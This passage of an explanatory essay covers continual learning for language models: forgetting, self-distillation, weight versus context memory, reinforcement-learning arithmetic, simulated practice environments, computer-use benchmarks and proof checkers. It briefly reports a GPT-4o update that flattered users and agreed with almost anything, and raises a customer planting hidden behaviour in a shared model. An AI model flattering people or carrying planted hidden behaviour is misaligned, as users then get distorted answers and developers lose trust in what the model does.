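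*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which introduced this related method, had reported the opposite. After training on a single programming task, the method had learned more and forgotten less than reinforcement learning. The disagreement matters for the bookkeeping model, which would learn hundreds of lessons in six months, because a method that looks safe after one lesson may not be safe after four.

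Wang and colleagues also found that self-distillation most harmed performance on tasks moderately similar to the training material. Training on mathematics, for example, lowered scores on hard science questions and logic puzzles. Performance improved on very similar tasks and mostly stayed the same or improved on very different ones. By that reasoning, training a model on invoices could make it worse at payroll without affecting its French.

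### Models that update themselves

In all these methods, somebody decides when to train and on what. Google has tried to build the updating into the model. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its own weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea by treating a network as a set of nested learning processes, some of which change quickly with the immediate context while slower ones retain stable patterns.

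Google's trial model, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, and beat several rival designs at finding facts in long documents. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the work's lead author, said he doubted it was enough for continual learning.

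In a preprint from November 2026, a model edited its own weights directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights a programming workspace without training tools and a set of graded mathematics answers. Its best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either changed nothing or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Nobody has yet replicated the result.

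### Is forgetting still the main problem?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers have worried too much about forgetting. Developers train language models in stages on very different data, from web pages to scored programming tasks. If each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one, the model would not work.

Size is part of the explanation. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so their dot product is nearer zero and a training step on one task affects the others less. Networks that have already learned from a lot of data also forget less than those that start untrained, and this benefit grows with size. Even when the score on an old task falls, the network's early layers often keep the old knowledge, and retraining only the final layers restores most of the lost performance.

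The case that forgetting can be managed is good for large developers, who have the old data, can mix it into new training, and can repeat a stage that goes wrong. It is weaker for a customer with a few hundred corrected payments and no access to the original data. Some of the evidence on model width comes from image models, and Transformer mentions signs that larger language models might forget more. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026) still treats forgetting as a practical problem, citing losses in reasoning, reading comprehension and instruction following.

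Earlier training can also make a network worse at learning later tasks, an effect called loss of plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained ordinary networks on long series of tasks and found that they eventually learned new ones no better than a shallow network would. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that standard techniques, such as steadily shrinking the weights during training, greatly reduce the effect. Some researchers also blame the abrupt switches between tasks in such experiments, whereas most jobs change more gradually.

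According to the essay, the main weakness is instead that language models do not learn a new field as efficiently as their training on a vast number of tasks would suggest. People's earlier learning speeds up their later learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new one may improve her understanding of the old ones.

Suppose a bookkeeper needs six months to learn the work at her first firm and two at her third, because she now knows what to ask. A model might need 1,000 corrected payments for its first firm and 950 for its third. It would have forgotten nothing, but its experience would barely have helped it learn the third firm's work. The essay gives no measurements of this kind, so its claim rests on the judgement of someone who works in the field. According to the essay, though, a model might not need continual learning for any particular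 goal, since models have produced new results in mathematics without it.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A lesson in the weights can be less useful than the same lesson in the context window. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements that a named person had directed a named film. The models could then say what the person had done, but they almost never gave the name when asked who had directed the film. Models can easily answer the same question when the statement is in the context window.

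Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which their model had never seen. They asked it direct questions about an article's contents and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed international aid that year.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Direct questions, correct but incomplete answers allowed | Indirect questions |
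|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Training on the text alone was nearly useless, so an owner who fine-tuned a model on the firm's manual might see little benefit. When incomplete answers were allowed, the model trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 15 points lower on indirect questions than on direct ones, while the self-distilled model scored only two points lower. The last row is a best case because the researchers always supplied the correct article, whereas a real search sometimes fails to find it.

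Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) reports the same problem with a different method, which replaces a long document's key-value cache with a much smaller one trained in advance. Training the small cache to predict the document's text was not enough, so the researchers had the model quiz itself about the document. The resulting cache worked as well as the full one and used 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, six months of the bookkeeper's words would take about 57 GB instead of 2.2 TB, though the tests used far shorter documents.

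Inc. Russia describes a similar method from the Georgia Institute of Technology, called Synapse, in which one model writes practice news stories and questions about new events for another. On invented events from the 2030s, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.1% of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 53.7% with an alternative method. But the updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, which most bookkeeping depends on. An ordinary database search remained better for figures such as a hurricane's wind speed.

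### Does a lesson have to reach the weights?

Patel argued in June 2026 that what a model learns from work is wasted unless it gets back into the weights. He thinks the most valuable information appears only in use, which reveals what firms need and what the model tends to get wrong. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. He estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their computing power to serve customers, and that almost none of this improves the model.

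The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* replies that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It points out that a day of work yields very little useful training data, so an update is either tiny or likely to cause forgetting. Zvi Mowshowitz, answering Patel's first essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expects memory, adapters and occasional fine-tuning to handle preferences like Patel's, but not radical changes.

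Which of them is right depends on the lesson. The fact about the supplier's duplicate invoices belongs in a note, because one remark is enough to create the note and the owner can delete it when the supplier changes its habits. Training the same fact into the weights would take more examples and make it harder to remove. The biologist's ability to recognize macrophages is better suited to the weights, since she learned it from many slides and can't fully describe it. Much of what a worker learns about a particular job is like the invoice fact, so Patel's argument seems stronger for deep niche skills than for the bookkeeper's work.

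Addressing his complaint about waste also doesn't require a model that learns all the time. A developer could collect the records of a year's use and train the next release on them, much as the support agents' assistant learned from old chats. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported training a model on records of its use several times a day. The model suggests the next few lines of code, and Cursor trains it on whether programmers accept or ignore the suggestions. This is learning from deployment, but every user gets the same model, and it has hundreds of millions of suggestions a day to learn from, far more data than one small firm's bookkeeping produces.

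### Why customers rarely get their own weights

A model with its own weights for each customer is expensive to run. To produce one token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, and one read can serve every user whose text the chip is processing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, an open model, runs efficiently only when it writes more than 2,400 texts at once. A person using a private copy alone might pay over a hundred times as much per token. If each employee has a model writing for three minutes of every hour, a firm needs 48,000 employees to keep 2,400 texts going. It could need far fewer if each employee ran many agents. Adapters avoid most of this cost because all customers can share the main weights.

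Feedback from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the training signals that kept flattery in check. A hostile user could do more harm on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many customers would stop one of them from planting a hidden behaviour in everyone's model.

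Privacy is easier to protect in notes than in weights. If an employee asks her firm to delete her salary records, the firm can remove a note containing them in seconds. Once the records have shaped the weights, the only sure remedy is to go back to a version from before that training and repeat all the training since then without them. Using a separate adapter for each customer limits the problem to that customer, but the same lesson may then have to be taught to each adapter separately.

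Auditors face a related difficulty, because a test covers only the weights as they were on the day of the test. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that businesses trust models because the weights stay the same: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Patel thinks it would be unwise to lock in safety rules for AI now, but that if governments want to evaluate developers, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before release. A firm would need a smaller version of this, such as a test on a few hundred old payments with known answers, which the model must pass after every update.

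By late 2026 the cheaper methods were in use, but most of the more ambitious ones were not. Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform train adapters for Gemini models. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of continual learning, many of them aimed at customer support, law and finance. It reports that systems which save memories and revise their own instructions, with a person approving the changes, are already arriving, and predicts that routine weight updates will come later, starting with high-volume work where the feedback is clear. One start-up, Engram, wants to train what it learns about a customer's work into the weights. Its website, quoted by an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, describes its models as "always training".

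Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. No large laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model that updates its weights from each customer's work, and in August Patel still wrote about such models as a future development.

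## Practising a job in simulation before deployment

A customer's corrections rarely change a model's weights, but a developer can have the model practise the customer's kind of work before release. Much of this practice is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can score. For bookkeeping, the developer might take the payments from a past month, hide the correct ledger, and write a program that compares the model's ledger with it.

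The model first makes several separate attempts at one task. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random. The checker gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then scores each attempt against the rest of its group. In GRPO, a common method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the formula is

score = (r − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

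Finally, the software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. Scores further from zero lead to larger adjustments.

Suppose the model tries eight times to reconcile an account and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt scores (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = 2.65 and each failed attempt scores −0.38.

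| Successes out of eight | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the weights don't change. The model learns nothing from eight failures, even if one was a single entry short of correct. The method is also crude because every token in an attempt gets the same score. If the model guessed an account code and happened to be right, training makes the guess more likely along with the careful steps around it.

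### Starting from a 1% chance

The model's weights change only when a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of such groups is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Groups that teach the model something | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 1% | 8% | about 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
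| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 10,000 |

Each success makes the next one more likely, so learning speeds up once it has begun. The slowest part is getting the first few successes, especially for rare, hard skills. A model has read a great deal about common tasks, so it seldom starts on one with a success rate as low as 0.01%, but it may well start that low on a skill that few people have written about.

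A developer can have the model attempt each task more times. According to Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, models often make hundreds or thousands of attempts. The developer can also start with easier versions of the task, give credit for partial success, or first train the model on experts' worked solutions so that it has some chance of succeeding. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. He mentions job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files. That many experts may not exist for a skill such as reading slides prepared the way the biologist's laboratory prepares them.

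*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a further problem with long tasks, which is that they give a model little information to learn from for the computing they use. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and an average of only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. On tasks that leading models complete about half the time, one attempt can run to more than a million tokens. The essay estimates that, for the same amount of computing, this kind of training yields roughly a millionth as much information as learning to predict text. It advises caution in drawing conclusions from these numbers. Also, one bit about whether a year's accounts balance is presumably more useful than one bit of web text.

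### Worlds that a developer can reset

Patel argued in June 2026 that models will master a kind of work only if it is replayable, or "grindable", and not just checkable by a program, as many researchers have assumed. Work is replayable if the developer can run thousands of attempts at it in parallel from the same starting point. Programming is ideal because a thousand copies of a model can each get an identical copy of a project with a missing feature, and the developer can see which attempts worked and what they did differently.

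Computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen, is also easy to check, since a developer can see whether an online order went through. But Amazon would soon detect and block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of Amazon, Gmail and Slack for models to practise on instead, though Patel says this takes a lot of labour. He thinks the labour required is an underrated reason why models improved more slowly at computer use than at programming or mathematics. He also mentions that training includes less high-quality visual data, and that video fills the context window quickly.

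A court case and a new business are harder still. Both eventually produce a result that anyone can check, but it may take years, and nobody can run the same trial again with a different opening speech. Suppose one way of arguing a case wins 50% of the time and another wins 55%. Telling them apart reliably from verdicts alone takes about 1,600 cases argued each way. A faithful simulator could run those in an afternoon, but nobody knows how to build one. No lawyer argues 3,200 similar cases, so good lawyers must be learning from much more than verdicts, perhaps from a judge's questions or a witness's hesitation. Patel argues that models will also need to learn from such scarce and ambiguous evidence, because in many fields no other evidence exists.

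Bookkeeping is somewhere in between. A developer can replay last year's payments as often as it likes, but it can't go back and ask the owner which vehicle a fuel payment was for. It would need a simulated owner who knows the answer and gives it only when asked.

A model might get round the problem by learning its own simulator. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what happens next in the game Minecraft. It then practised inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds without playing the real game during training. Another system, EfficientZero V2, combines a learned simulator with planning. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15 of them. It failed badly on some that require long exploration, scoring 100 on Private Eye against about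 70,000 for people. These games are small worlds with fixed rules, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has shown a learned simulator rich and general enough to train a language model for the range of work it does.

### Computer use in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is the test that best fits Patel's example. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model files an expense claim in an old web portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts with bank records, find an employee number in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

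Live websites were an obstacle for the designers, as they were for the developers, because they change their layout, block bots and keep histories that nobody can reproduce. The laboratory therefore built its own versions of 31 sites. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, building the files and writing the checkers themselves. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes in the scoring. This supports Patel's claim that good practice environments take a lot of labour, at least with the models of early 2026.

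Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes. On *OSWorld 2.0* it completed 20.6%, the best result in June, and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. In the late-November table on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% and earned 77.7% of the partial credit. A second entry for Opus 5 in the same table, apparently with the same settings, shows 31.4% and 68.3%. The two entries most likely come from different releases of the test. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* page, the June and August releases differ in both tasks and grading. The share of tasks that the best model completed therefore rose to roughly 1.5 to 2 times its June level in five months.

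An employer would care more about completion than partial credit. The two higher figures for Opus 5 imply that it earned an average of about 60% of the credit on the tasks it failed to complete. An expense claim that is 60% finished still needs a person to find out what is missing. Two people completed every task while the designers were checking it, which shows that the tasks are possible, but this did not test people under the models' single-attempt limit.

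The models tested in June for *OSWorld 2.0* lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. The paper attributes most failures to problems like these rather than to clicking and typing. The models spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Of the models analysed by task length, none completed a task that took people more than 163 minutes. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, scored models on more than 2,800 intermediate goals and found that some still make mistakes when clicking. Opus 5 scored 75.7%.

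These results fit Patel's explanation, but they don't prove it. He expects computer use to improve a lot once models can build good copies of websites, so he would have predicted slow progress before such copies existed and fast progress afterwards. Someone who thinks models are simply getting better at everything would also have predicted the rise. The XLANG Lab has released its sites and tasks, so developers can practise their models on something very similar to the test. A model that does well on these sites may do less well on systems nobody has copied. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that researchers who tested agents on six platforms, including phones and Macs, still found a significant gap between agents and people in November.

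OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model needs roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forty minutes is less than half the human median, but OpenAI estimated the times in a simulation, and Steel.dev notes that OpenAI used only part of the test.

### Are people a million times more efficient?

Patel writes that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Only the top of that range gives a ratio of a million, and ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000.

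Published counts allow a narrower estimate. Recordings of young children suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults, or tens of millions by age 12. BabyLM, a research competition on training models with little data, uses a round figure of 100 million words by age 13. Two Chinese developers report training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. The table assumes four tokens for every three words.

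| Language that a person takes in | Tokens | DeepSeek-V3 used | Qwen 3 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million words by age 12 | 53 million | 280,000 times as much | 680,000 times as much |
| 100 million words by age 13 | 133 million | 110,000 times as much | 270,000 times as much |
| Patel's estimate, by adulthood | 200 million | 74,000 times as much | 180,000 times as much |

A factor of a few hundred thousand is therefore easier to defend than a million, though the leading closed models may have used more text than these two. But this compares only amounts of data, and the two learners end up with very different skills. Some of the extra text went towards things a 13-year-old has not learned, such as tax law, a dozen programming languages and most of the world's written languages.

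*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raises the objection that people bring prior knowledge to a new task. A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much they rely on it. Players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty minutes when the researchers made objects such as ladders, monsters and keys unrecognisable. Hiding the meaning of objects in a related game hardly affected a learning program, because it had no prior knowledge of what they were for.

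Some of that knowledge may come from evolution. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied good learning rules and drives, but hardly a finished set of weights. He also points out that evolution and upbringing can't explain why an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while a model that has already read most of the web still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. This comparison is more relevant to learning a job than the count of childhood words.

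Another objection is that children learn what words mean by seeing and touching things. By the essay's estimate, the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, or 300 terabytes by the age of 12. Forty trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes, so by this measure the child has received more data than the model. Patel counts the senses as only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would leave the model with far more. The estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens. Patel and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answer that people who are born blind miss nearly all of this data and are as intelligent as anyone else. That is good evidence that the volume of visual data doesn't explain how people learn.

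The brain is also larger than any current model, if one connection between neurons counts as one weight, and larger models need less data. A standard formula for a language model's loss is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the best use of a fixed computing budget makes the size term 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which allows D to fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel gets roughly ten. If the formula holds that far outside the range of the experiments, size accounts for very little of a gap of 100,000.

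Driving offers a comparison at more similar levels of skill. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even if all sixteen earlier years of life count as training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of this difference to the car's small computer, which can run only a small model, so developers compensate with more data. Byrnes replies that no known learning program could spend 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Testing this would settle much of the disagreement, but nobody has tried it.

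Finally, optimists object that a developer pays for training only once. Spread over a billion users, Qwen 3's 36 trillion training tokens come to 36,000 each, less than a person takes in on an ordinary day at Patel's rate. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks, but in a niche the cost is spread over few jobs.

### Will enough practice teach a model how to learn?

According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that they will not have to prepare a model for each job. They expect that a model that has practised millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will become good at planning, recovering from errors and picking up new skills within a session. It could then learn bookkeeping at a particular firm much as it learned the rules of an unfamiliar game.

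The rapid gains on games with hidden rules are evidence for the bet, although developers may have trained on similar games. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a cleaner experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026). Before teaching a language model any language, they trained it to predict meaningless patterns on a grid, each generated by a different random rule. The model had to work out each rule from what came before. It then learned from ordinary text up to 1.6 times faster than a model without this preparation, and did better than a model that had started with ten times as much web text. Practice at finding rules evidently helped the model learn something quite different. However, the benefit was modest, and the model was trained on prediction, not scored attempts.

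As part of his case against the bet, Patel points out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories pay for their models to practise building PowerPoint slides and financial models in Excel. People don't have to practise with every program they might one day use, and a laboratory that expected its models to learn on the job would have little reason to pay for this practice. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes progress as piecemeal. He writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers build many simulated settings to teach models a narrow set of tasks, while people generalize much further from far less practice.

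The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because teaching a skill once before release can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this argument for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one company.

The drop from 83.5% on the original OSWorld to 20.6% on its successor is compatible with a good deal of transfer from short tasks to long ones, because long tasks offer more chances to fail. The new tasks take people about 48 times as long. If a long task were 48 short ones in a row, each with an independent 83.5% chance of success, a model would complete about 0.02% of the long tasks. Opus 4.8 completed about a thousand times as many. The comparison is rough, because the steps in a long task are probably easier than whole short tasks and errors are not independent.

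A reader's reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that practising in simulation could work even if individual models remain slow learners. Thousands of copies could identify the skills they lacked, build simulations to practise them and train the next version. As a group, they might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. Echoing Patel's point about replayability, the reader makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

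### Specialists and general models

If general practice transfers poorly, a model built for one kind of work should beat a general one at that work. Computer use is a good test because several companies sell systems made for it. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists the company's own specialist model, Navigator n2, alongside general models. The table below adds results from Snorkel AI and Steel.dev.

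| System | Type | Partial credit | Tasks completed | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 77.9% | 41.7% | Its developer, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | General | 77.7% | 44.3% | A partner in the benchmark |
| Simular Sai | Built for computer use | 73.0% | 28.3% | Its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 72.6% | | Its developer, on part of the test |
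| Navigator n2, medium effort | Built for computer use | 65.2% | | Its developer |
| Claude Opus 5, medium effort | General | 64.9% | 33.0% | A partner in the benchmark |

The general models lead, but Navigator n2 is about level with Opus 5 when both use medium effort. Opus 5 has a second medium-effort entry at 60.5%, which would put Navigator n2 slightly ahead. These comparisons are not properly controlled, and Steel.dev notes that results from people unconnected to the benchmark are still rare.

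The OSWorld team verifies a table of results for the older, shorter test. In the August copy on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) page, the general model Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on its single run. That was the highest score in the category for models, including specialist ones, that work without extra information about the screen's contents or the ability to act through code. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent leads the full table with 90.2%. So in the closest thing to an independent comparison, specialist training alone did not beat the best general model, though a different set-up did. Simpler tasks may leave little to compare, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that specialised agents can now do nearly all the easier, single-app tasks in AndroidWorld, a test of phone use.

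Many specialist AI systems in 2026 are general models with something added. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, beat the ordinary version on a legal test. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), by a computer scientist who had consulted on accounting software, recommends this approach for assigning invoices to ledger accounts. An invoice shows the supplier's name and the total, but almost never the account, because the supplier doesn't know how its customer keeps its books. A general model therefore can't read the account off the page. A model trained only on the firm's invoices could imitate past entries without understanding what they meant. The essay suggests giving a general model the firm's own examples and rules, and having an accountant handle the uncertain cases. It reports no tests, but its argument fits the bookkeeper's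 work well.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for specialists in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that when computing power is limited, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that spreads its effort over many, and that tasks learned together can interfere with each other. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and made large gains through training and design specific to that problem. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is a weak argument against general models for office work, because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no patterns, whereas invoices, receipts and contracts have a lot in common.

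Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general learners. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet an ordinary computer program plays far better, so they conclude that even he is good only by human standards. They argue that people adapt superbly to the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for and poorly to most others, and feel general only because they can't see their own limitations. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

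Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right about chess, but this makes little difference when comparing models with people at work. People created jobs like bookkeeping for other people to do, so human learning only has to be general enough to cover them. Goldfeder and colleagues would stop using human performance as the target, but like Chollet, they would judge a system by how quickly it learns new skills.

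## Solving one hard problem

The bookkeeper sometimes has a puzzle to solve only once. A customer pays $4,317.22 in a single transfer without saying which of his twelve open invoices it covers. She adds up a few invoices, sees that the total is $60 short, and swaps one for another. There are 4,096 combinations, so finding the right one may take all afternoon, but she can check any one of them by adding up its invoices.

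Models work on hard problems in the same loop. The model proposes an answer, a checker tests it, and the model revises the answer or starts again. The checker may be a program that adds up figures, runs code or checks a proof line by line. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of checker to change a model's weights, but a user who needs only one right answer can use the loop without changing them.

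The check also has to match the question. Thirty open invoices can be combined in about a billion ways. If they total $50,000, there are only five million possible sums in cents, so a typical sum matches a couple of hundred combinations. Adding up the invoices would confirm every one of these, although the customer meant only one combination.

### What a low chance of success costs

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Let E be the average cost of reaching the first success. The user always pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so

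E = c + (1 − p)·E, which gives E = c/p

If each attempt costs $20 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem, a solution costs $20,000 on average. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about three thousand.

The formula assumes that a checker can recognize a right answer. The table shows the results if the checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones.

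| Chance of success per attempt | Average cost per solution | Accepted answers that are right, perfect checker | Accepted answers that are right, 1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | 100% | 92% |
| 1% | $2,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.01% | $200,000 | 100% | 1% |

In the third row, an expert would have to read about eleven accepted answers to find a correct one. At $2,000 a reading, that costs more than all the attempts. With a perfect checker, a user can keep paying for attempts until one succeeds, even if each has only a tiny chance.

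A checker is even more useful if it can test parts of an answer. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes the whole proof before checking, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries, which means writing 10,240 steps. If it checks each step before going on, it needs about two tries per step, or 20 in all. But somebody has to know what the ten steps are, and in research, working them out is often the hardest part.

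The strictest checker in wide use for mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether every step follows from basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

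### Training on the problem during the attempt

The formula treats p as fixed, but a developer can raise it by training the model on the problem as it tries to solve it. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, the system behind its silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. (Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, says *Nature* published the paper in November 2025.) For the hardest problems, the system generated millions of variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. It tried to prove them, Lean checked the proofs, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, but it took days rather than the hours contestants had.

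The easier variants give the model some successes to learn from, and what it learns may carry over to the original.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that a round of practice on variants of the problem after every 1,000 failed attempts doubles this chance. The model then needs about 2,850 attempts on average, instead of 10,000 without practice. If each round of practice uses as much computing as 1,000 attempts, the average total is equivalent to about 5,300 attempts, which is still only slightly more than half of 10,000. If practice on the variants does not help with the original problem, the computing used for it is wasted.

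Only this method changes the model itself. The change is lost if the developer goes back to the old weights for the next problem.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements of solutions rarely include the number of attempts, so they are weak evidence about p. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." Its benchmark, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the problems and the budget in advance.

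The problems come from a website where Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 that he thought especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

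Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, but Astra's full run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per problem solved. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five problems.

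| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three extra problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped all of those attempts before they succeeded. By the formula, a solution to problem 548 costs about $1,100. The actual cost is probably higher, because a failed attempt tends to use up its whole budget.

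Astra also made 172 attempts at the other problems, and all of them failed. That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. Instead, they all came from five, and Astra solved two of those every time. So p varies enormously between problems, and is close to 7% for hardly any of them. A problem with a one-in-three chance would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time, so more attempts may solve a few more problems. But the average chance on the unsolved problems is probably below 2%. The attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and most of that was spent on attempts that failed.

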